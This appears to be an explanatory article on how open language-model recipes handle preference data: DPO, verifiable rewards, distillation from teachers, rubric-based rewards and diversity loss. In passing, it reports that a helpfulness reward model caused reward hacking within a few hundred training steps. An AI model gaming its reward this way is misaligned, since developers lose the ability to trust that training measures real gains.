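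Ai2 built RL-Zero as a research tool. With most open models, outsiders can't see the pretraining data, so they can't tell whether reinforcement learning taught the model to solve a benchmark's problems or helped it recall ones it had already seen. Ettinger and colleagues point to research in which meaningless rewards worked as well as correct ones, apparently because the model had seen the problems before. To rule this out, they removed overlaps between RL-Zero's training problems and the base model's data.

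Even RL-Zero isn't entirely free of post-training influence. Ai2 put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of pretraining to prepare the base model for later stages. If tuned assistants wrote some of that text, the base model had already learned to imitate them. Olmo 3 Think also gets its reward for open-ended chat from an AI judge. If RL-Zero's general version does the same, only the versions trained purely on maths, code or checkable constraints are free of preference rewards.

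### Two recipes that kept preferences and skipped RLVR

By contrast, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Swiss model Apertus, both from 2025, used preference data. Hugging Face trained the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 with a variant of DPO and no reinforcement learning. For direct answers, it used the preference data from Ai2's Tülu 3, which includes GPT-4o's ratings. For longer reasoning, it ranked responses from Qwen3 32B above those from Qwen3 0.6B, as Ai2 later did for Olmo 3 Think.

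Apertus's preference training used an algorithm that learns from a reward score for each response and doesn't need preference pairs. Counting pairs would therefore miss this training, just as it misses the judge in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

Apertus was still weak at chat after preference training. In Ai2's tests, its 70-billion-parameter instruct version scored 19.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 70.4 on IF-Eval, while the much smaller OLMo 2 32B, which had both preference tuning and RLVR, scored 38.0 and 85.8. Apertus also scored 0.3 on AIME 2024, which is less surprising for a model without reasoning training. The two models also differ in their base models and SFT data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of skipping RLVR.

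### Teachers that learned from preferences

Distillation can pass preferences from a teacher model to a student, as it did in Llama 2. The student's developer can still truthfully report using no preference pairs.

Amazon built Rufus-Air's nine million SFT examples from 17 public datasets and generated no new responses. Chang and colleagues trace the existing responses to DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, Kimi K2, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and several other models, which they call "upstream generation dependencies". Ai2's SFT data for Olmo 3 also draws on Qwen and DeepSeek models.

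Developers disclose the preference training of some of these teachers:

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's preference training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rufus-Air | 66,000 AI-labelled pairs |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of R1 | INTELLECT-3 | The original R1 used 66,000 pairs |
| Qwen3-32B | Smaller Qwen3 models; Rufus-Air | Reward model trained on human preferences; amount not disclosed |
| Kimi K2 | Rufus-Air | Preference datasets and rubric-based comparisons; amount not disclosed |
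| o3-mini | Phi-4-reasoning | Not disclosed |
| Magistral Medium | Magistral Small | None after the instruct checkpoint |
| Not named | MiMo-7B | Not disclosed |

Xiaomi describes MiMo's SFT data only as a mix of open-source and "proprietary distilled data", so outsiders cannot trace it further.

A small model can learn to reason about maths without a teacher. Mistral trained one version of Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, on Magistral Medium's solutions and another with reinforcement learning alone. They scored 65.4 and 65.8 on AIME 2024, while combining both methods gave 70.7. However, both versions started from an instruct model, and Mistral used general instructions for a tenth of the teacher-trained version's SFT data to preserve other skills. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a small model could learn to chat without a teacher.

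### Millions of pairs behind a borrowed reward model

Developers can also inherit preferences by using someone else's reward model. Amazon used a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family in Rufus-Air's RLHF stage. Skywork trained that family on about 26 million preference pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million. People verified a smaller set of labels, which language models used as a guide to label and filter far more data.

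That is about 18 times the number of human comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2, although most of Skywork's labels come from models.

Adding up preference data across recipes is misleading when the recipes share a reward model. If ten developers use a reward model trained on 26 million pairs, all ten of their models depend on those pairs, but a total that adds 26 million for each recipe would count the same labels ten times. It is better to record the reward model as a shared dependency and count its data once.

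### How Qwen3's small models learned from the large ones

Alibaba's six smaller Qwen3 models are an unusually clear case of inheritance because Alibaba also trained their teachers and described the teachers' preference stage. *Qwen3 Technical Report* divides the distillation into two phases.

In the off-policy phase, the student is trained to imitate responses that the teachers generated in thinking and non-thinking modes. In the on-policy phase, the student generates its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities at each point toward those of the teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B. This teaches the student how to continue from its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teachers' responses.

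The Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with direct reinforcement learning. Both started from the same off-policy distilled 8B checkpoint and used only maths and coding prompts. The figures in brackets give the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Measure | Starting checkpoint | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 (90.0) | 67.6 (90.0) | 74.4 (93.3) |
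| AIME 2025 | 42.8 (83.3) | 55.5 (83.3) | 65.5 (86.7) |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which is reasonable for a company that already has one. The Qwen team concludes from the figures in brackets that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, expands what a model can solve. The evidence for that is slim, because each AIME has 30 problems and the difference is one problem per test.

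This comparison doesn't show whether a small model needs preference data, because neither method trained on chat prompts. Alibaba needed little compute to pass on what the large models had learned, so it had no reason to collect separate preference data for each small one.

The finished small models follow instructions well. Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode scored 72.5 on IF-Eval in Alibaba's tests, compared with the 61.0 Xiaomi reported for MiMo-7B-RL, which has about four times as many parameters. MiMo scored higher on AIME 2024, 68.2 to 48.3. Qwen's advantage on IF-Eval may come from its teachers' general training, but that training also included verifiable rewards for following instructions, so preferences aren't necessarily the reason.

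### One student with several specialist teachers

In 2026, several developers extended on-policy distillation to many teachers. Interconnects' technical outline traces multi-teacher on-policy distillation to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in January 2026. The developer uses SFT followed by reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each domain, such as maths, coding or tool use. A general student then writes its own responses to prompts from every domain, and the relevant specialist scores each token.

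For a prompt $x$ with teacher $\pi_{T(x)}$, the student minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{T(x)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. This quantity is the reverse KL divergence, and it reaches zero when student and teacher assign the same probabilities.

Suppose the student picks "unfortunately" with a probability of 0.4 while writing the rejection email. If the teacher gives that word a probability of 0.1, the term is $\log 4 = 1.39$, and training makes the word less likely. At 0.8, the term is $-0.69$, and training makes it more likely. Each token gets its own score, so a 200-token email provides 200 scores, while a preference reward model gives one score for the whole response.

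The equation behind DPO shows how completely this can transmit preferences. If a teacher had been trained perfectly in an RLHF stage, its probabilities would be those of its reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and normalised. Substituting that into the student's objective gives

$$\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

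The last term doesn't depend on the student. Minimising the rest is the same as maximising the RLHF objective, so the student would be optimising the teacher's preference reward without using the reward model. Real teachers don't come close to the optimal solution, and developers often stop RLHF early on purpose. The student then inherits whatever the teacher learned, including its mistakes.

Whether this happens in a given model depends on which specialists had preference training:

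| Model | Teachers | Preference training in the teachers |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | About six | Not specified in the Interconnects outline, which mentions only "older style" recipes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Rubric-based rewards for tasks that are hard to verify, with a "minimal" set of human annotations |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten, in two rounds | The pipeline includes RLHF with a generative reward model |

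The outline lists reasoning, coding, maths and agentic domains for Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA used RLHF, so preferences entered the pipeline somewhere, but this doesn't show which teachers carried them into the final round. The number of teachers is a poor guide, because one chat specialist with preference training could shape most of a model's conversational style even if a dozen maths and coding specialists contributed no preferences.

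Other developers combine specialists differently. For MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, three specialists generated solutions for training the general model through SFT before a final run of reinforcement learning. In the Interconnects conversation, Finbarr Timbers says he suspects that Chinese labs distil from leading closed models as well as from their own specialists. If he is right, some open models depend on preference data that no open developer has described.

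### How much of a teacher's preference training survives?

Tracing a model's teachers can show that it depends on preference data somewhere upstream, but not how much of that signal reached the model. The available scores suggest that the amount varies a great deal.

DeepSeek's distilled models suggest that a model trained on a teacher's outputs may not inherit much of the teacher's preference training. R1 scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 in DeepSeek's tests, but Ai2 measured only 26.2 for the 32B model that DeepSeek distilled from it with SFT. Qwen3 32B, which had its own preference stage, scored 75.6 in Ai2's tests. The training examples may partly explain the distilled model's low score. If DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1's second SFT stage, they predate the 400 steps in which R1 learned from preference rewards, so the distilled model had little of that training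 to inherit.

In Alibaba's tests, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.1 on Arena-Hard in thinking mode, while an 8B model distilled from R1 scored 17.6. The on-policy distillation used for Qwen3-1.7B may preserve more of a teacher's style than the SFT used for the 8B model, but the two also differ in their base models, teachers and prompts.

Alibaba could test how much of Qwen3-32B's Arena-Hard gain from general reinforcement learning a student keeps, since it has the checkpoints from before and after that stage. It would distill the same small model separately from each checkpoint and compare the students' scores. To separate the effect of the preference reward from those of the stage's other rewards, it would need a third teacher, trained in the same stage without the preference reward model.

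## Why did the separate preference stage disappear from many leading recipes?

The best-supported explanation is that preferences moved into reinforcement learning, where many developers that train without DPO have a reward model or an AI judge score responses. Verifiable rewards can replace preference pairs for maths and coding, but controlled experiments show that they can't for chat. The remaining explanations are plausible but mostly untested, because few developers publish results with and without the preference stage.

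Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3 with Nathan Lambert at Ai2, says that after R1 "basically everyone else" dropped DPO and moved preferences into the reward. He said this in an Interconnects conversation about *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), a set of slides that traces post-training from InstructGPT to the present.

The main recipes for Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 don't mention DPO, which had been close to standard a few years earlier. Hugging Face still used a variant of it for SmolLM3. NVIDIA tested DPO as a way to stop Nemotron 3 Nano from hallucinating tool calls, but left it out of the released model because reinforcement learning worked about as well. R1 can't be the reason DeepSeek's recipes lack DPO, because V3, released a month before R1, had no DPO stage either.

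| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards supply the gains that pairs once did | Training on checkable tasks alone improves chat about as much as training on preferences |
| AI judges and rubrics replaced pairs | Recipes without DPO still reward quality, and the new rewards work as well as the old ones |
| DPO repairs rough SFT | DPO helps most after SFT on other models' outputs, and less after SFT on on-policy data |
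| Fashion | Developers drop the stage without testing it, and tests show that it still helps |
| Organisation | Small teams keep DPO, and large ones replace it with something more complex |

### Can verifiable rewards replace preferences?

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Every run trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and the same number of prompts (5,000), and only the choice of prompts and the reward varied. In some runs a program checked maths answers. In others a preference reward model from the Skywork family, which Amazon also used for Rufus-Air, scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer.

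| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, program check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Maths with the check, then chat with the reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

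The base model could barely hold a conversation, so training it on maths problems with checkable answers improved its chat a great deal. But its AlpacaEval score reached less than half of what training with a reward model on chat prompts achieved. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3.

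Preference training substituted for maths training better than the reverse. The model trained on chat prompts with preference rewards almost matched the maths-trained model on MATH-500 and HumanEval, although its answers were never checked for correctness during training. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may partly encode correctness.

This probably wouldn't hold for long reasoning, because the experiments limited responses to 3,072 tokens and ran for only 60 iterations, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and gained 62 points on AIME. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model had already caused reward hacking within a few hundred steps.

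AI judges scored the chat responses. When Yin and colleagues switched to a second judge, the ranking stayed the same, but the AlpacaEval gap between preference training on chat and training with maths checking shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. The two-stage run in the last row trained for twice as long as the others, so its higher maths scores may reflect the extra training as well as the order of the rewards.

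Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, likewise found that long reasoning learned through RLVR doesn't carry over well to open-ended tasks such as planning meals. They had models reason before answering everyday prompts, rewarded the answers with a preference reward model, and reported gains of 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks.

Verifiable rewards are not enough even for instruction-following, which many recipes treat as checkable. *VerIF* (2025) describes training data in which about 78% of the constraints are "soft", meaning that code can't check them. For the tactful email, code could check the word limit but not the tone. Tülu 3's SFT model did much worse when trained with only code checks than when a language model also judged the soft constraints.

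The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a common reason for skipping preference tuning in reasoning and agent work, which is that it works well for shaping taste but poorly for improving correctness. Ai2's results contradict the claim about correctness, since DPO raised Tülu 3 8B's MATH score by 10.5 points. The guide's usual path also starts from an instruct model, which may already have had preference training.

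### How rubrics can take over from pairs

Many recipes without DPO still reward quality. R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 all use a reward model or an AI judge for open-ended responses. MiMo-7B, Magistral and INTELLECT-3 don't, so the explanation doesn't cover every recipe.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test of whether the new rewards work as well as the old ones. Its method uses no human preference labels or reference answers and doesn't train a reward model. Before training, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model turns explicit constraints into code. The same rubric and code checks then apply to every response to that prompt.

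During training, a Qwen model judges each rubric criterion as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. The rubric score $s_r$ is the weighted average. The code score $s_c$ is the share of checks passed, and the global score $s_g$ is the judge's overall mark out of 10, divided by 10. The reward is

$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the overall mark. If a prompt has no checkable constraints, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1+\alpha$.

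Suppose the rubric for the tactful email has three criteria:

- It gives a reason for the decision (weight 3, met).
- It doesn't blame the reader (weight 2, partly met).
- It suggests a next step (weight 1, not met).

The rubric score is 4 out of 6, or 0.67. The email is under 150 words but omits the colleague's name, so it passes one of the two checks. With an overall mark of 8 and $\alpha=1$, the reward is 0.66. Weng and colleagues reduce $\alpha$ during training because they think a general impression matters more early on and specific requirements matter more once responses are decent.

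Training four models on 13,000 prompts for instruction-following, writing and advice on decisions raised their average scores on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Qwen3-4B gained 20.4 points on creative writing. Reasoning scores mostly held up, and the largest drop was 0.7 points on GPQA Diamond.

The most informative result comes from a comparison with the Skywork reward model, with the prompts, settings and training budget held the same. The model being trained was a 7B distillation of R1.

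| Reward | IF-Eval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork preference reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall mark and code checks | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

On writing, the full reward led the preference reward model by only 0.6 points, which is about how much scores vary between runs. It led by much more on the two instruction-following tests, where a rubric can list exactly what the prompt requires. So in this setting, a rubric can match a reward model trained on millions of preference pairs at judging writing, and beat it at checking explicit requirements.

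There is less evidence on whether people would agree. Weng and colleagues included a blinded comparison with three non-expert annotators, but they treat it only as a sanity check. GPT-5 and the Qwen judge may also have learned their standards from preference data, in which case the method reuses the judgements in that data. When they replaced GPT-5 with an open-weight model, accuracy at ranking responses fell slightly, from 85.1 to 84.5 on the RewardBench v2 benchmark, but they didn't repeat the training with the new rubrics.

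Moving preferences into the reward was also partly a return to older practice, since OpenAI and Meta had used reward models this way for InstructGPT and Llama 2. DPO became attractive because it avoided the work of setting up and running reinforcement learning. A developer that has already built a large reinforcement learning system for maths and coding has done much of that work, so adding a judge to the same run may be easier than maintaining a separate stage. However, no developer has published a comparison of the resources each approach needs that would settle this.

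### Does DPO mainly repair rough SFT?

Lambert hypothesizes that how much DPO helps depends on the data a model was trained on beforehand. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 largely on responses from Qwen and DeepSeek models, which differ a lot from anything Olmo 3's base model would write. Lambert thinks SFT on such data leaves "very rough edges" that DPO smooths. A developer that generates SFT data with earlier versions of its own model would have fewer rough edges to smooth, so DPO would add less.

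Several results fit this explanation. DPO improved Olmo 3 Think after SFT on other models' reasoning, even though further SFT made it worse. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which covers models for formal reasoning, compares SFT and DPO checkpoints directly. The two 4B checkpoints solved 7,213 problems in common, while the DPO model alone solved another 25 and the SFT model alone another eight. DPO's most consistent gains were in reliability and the quality of the reasoning traces. That looks like smoothing, but the researchers didn't vary the source of the SFT data.

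Delta learning is a rival account in which the gain comes from the difference in quality between the two responses. Geng and colleagues improved Tülu 3's SFT model by 6.2 points with DPO and by 5.2 with SimPO, another algorithm for learning from pairs, so the benefit doesn't depend on DPO specifically. Their theory doesn't require a rough starting model either, though such a model might improve more.

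Lambert's hypothesis also does poorly at predicting who dropped DPO. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on R1's outputs and Amazon trained Rufus-Air on responses from many models, so both should have had rough edges to repair, yet neither used DPO. Lambert recalled that NVIDIA had used DPO on smaller Nemotron models and guessed that Ultra would not need it, but said he hadn't confirmed this. NVIDIA's account of Ultra lists RLVR, RLHF and distillation. That fits his guess, but it fits equally well with preference training having changed form, because Ultra still has a preference reward.

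A direct test would run SFT twice from the same base model, once on another model's responses and once on the base model's own filtered responses. It would then apply the same DPO recipe to both checkpoints to see whether the gain from DPO shrinks. The preference pairs would need to be sampled separately from each checkpoint, because a shared set might suit one checkpoint better.

### Was it fashion?

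Timbers thinks preference tuning may be undervalued. He suspects that fashion drove some of the changes more than a full set of ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) did. He cites NVIDIA's gains from RLHF on Nemotron 3 Super, but those gains can't be confirmed from NVIDIA's published results. Ai2's test of the 7B Olmo 3 Think recipe without DPO is better evidence, because it shows that at least one reasoning model still benefited from a stage that others had dropped.

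DPO's rise had little to do with careful comparison either. In the post that launched Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues recall that DPO appeared in May 2023 but produced no influential models until late that year, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Every serious open model was soon expected to include preference tuning. Lambert and colleagues also predicted that preference datasets would grow to about as many prompts as SFT datasets. Instead, the number of preference pairs fell from 29% of the number of SFT examples for Tülu 3 8B to 9% for Olmo 3 Think.

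But some developers had technical reasons. DeepSeek limited preference rewards after seeing them damage coding, and Amazon chose RLHF over DPO to keep its data on-policy. Neither company published a comparison with DPO. This is consistent with Timbers's view, but they may have run the comparison and kept it private.

### Do small teams keep DPO?

Lambert says Olmo 3 was about as complex a project as Ai2 could organise. Ai2 added reasoning to its existing recipe because that was simpler than rebuilding R1's, although he thinks the R1 approach could ultimately produce better results. Tülu 3's three stages similarly came from Ai2 trying to beat Meta's Llama 3 post-training with a smaller team than Meta's, which had about 200 people according to the launch post. A large company can have each group improve a specialist model and then merge the models.

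A small team at Thomson Reuters also kept DPO. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes models that at most three dozen engineers and scientists built from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. Their pipeline has two DPO stages before reinforcement learning.

Team size doesn't reliably predict the choice, though. Lambert describes Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as a simple recipe from a new team, and its outline goes from specialist reinforcement learning to SFT and then a final reinforcement learning run, with no DPO. Limited capacity explains why Ai2 kept a recipe that worked, but a team starting fresh in 2026 could choose a simple one without preference pairs.

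### Does preference training make answers too alike?

One possible drawback of DPO is that it narrows the range of a model's responses. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured response diversity in 13 Olmo 3 7B checkpoints. They drew 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and removed any reasoning before comparing the final answers.

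They used four measures, which separate variety of wording from variety of content:

- a count of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length
- the average distance in meaning between responses, using sentence embeddings
- how often responses contradict one another, according to a classifier
- the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different responses there are

For example, 16 versions of the tactful email might score high on the first measure because they use different words, but low on the second because they all offer the same apology and reason. Roughly this happened to Olmo 3, whose wording stayed varied or became more varied while its average Vendi score fell from 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models.

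The table gives changes in distance in meaning, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT caused nearly all of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to training on traces from only two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. In the Instruct line, DPO accounts for about a third of the loss, but the table doesn't show how diversity changed before DPO. Ai2 started Instruct's SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint, so diversity first fell to 38%, then rose to 62% as the model trained on responses from more sources. DPO cut it back to 39%.

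Karouzos and colleagues think DPO removed little from Think because little was left to remove. That is plausible, but Instruct was also trained on different pairs, some of them ranked by a GPT-4.1 judge. Separating the two causes would require training both SFT checkpoints on the same pairs.

A loss of diversity isn't always harmful, since a model that stops making varied mistakes also becomes less diverse. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct responses alone. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the drop remained, so most of it came from removing errors. The share remaining was 38% on MBPP, another coding test, 57–64% on maths and 83% on IF-Eval. These figures cover post-training as a whole, so they don't show how much of DPO's share of the drop came from removing errors.

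No such correction is possible for creative writing. The Vendi score for stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Training therefore helps a user who wants one good story but may hurt one who wants ten different ideas.

Lost diversity is a real drawback of Instruct's DPO stage, but it only weakly explains why the stage became less common elsewhere. Narrower responses could be a reason to avoid DPO before reinforcement learning, since GRPO needs responses that earn different rewards. But in Ai2's AIME tests, DPO made the model more likely to succeed at least once in repeated attempts. In both lines, SFT also made responses far less diverse than the base model's, and developers haven't abandoned SFT.

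### Human labels had already left open recipes

Fully open recipes switched from human to AI labels before RLVR arrived, so RLVR didn't cause the switch. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind many early DPO models, appeared in 2023 with ratings from a language model. A year later, Lambert and colleagues still considered it arguably the best preference data in open recipes, although it had only about 60,000 examples. Tülu 3, released two months before R1, then used several times as many AI-labelled pairs.

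Money is a better explanation. Lambert and colleagues say open groups couldn't afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, while Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost roughly $10,000. Large companies could pay people to label preferences. Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, which reviews the field around the release of Llama 3.1, lists human preference labels among the ingredients common to Apple's, Meta's and NVIDIA's recipes.

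Some large companies kept using human labels after adopting RLVR. Alibaba and Z.ai trained reward models on human preferences in 2025, and NVIDIA added newer human comparisons for Nemotron 3 Super. Whether a developer uses DPO is therefore a separate choice from whether it uses human annotators. Ai2, for example, kept DPO without any annotators.

### What a missing stage in a report can prove

All these explanations rely on what developers choose to write down. When Timbers suggested that the largest labs don't need pairs like those used in delta learning, Lambert replied, "Or they don't tell us." He makes a similar point about Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Their recipes look simpler than those with many specialist teachers, perhaps partly because of how the companies described their work.

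DeepSeek's R1 preprint described the preference rewards but not the number of preference pairs, which became public only eight months later in the *Nature* paper.

Ai2's released data and code let outsiders check that the RL-Zero recipe has no preference pairs. An explicit statement, such as DeepSeek's that distillation had "entirely replaced" V4's mixed reinforcement learning stage, is weaker but still useful evidence. If a report never mentions DPO, the developer may have skipped it, used it on a specialist model, or considered it too minor to describe.
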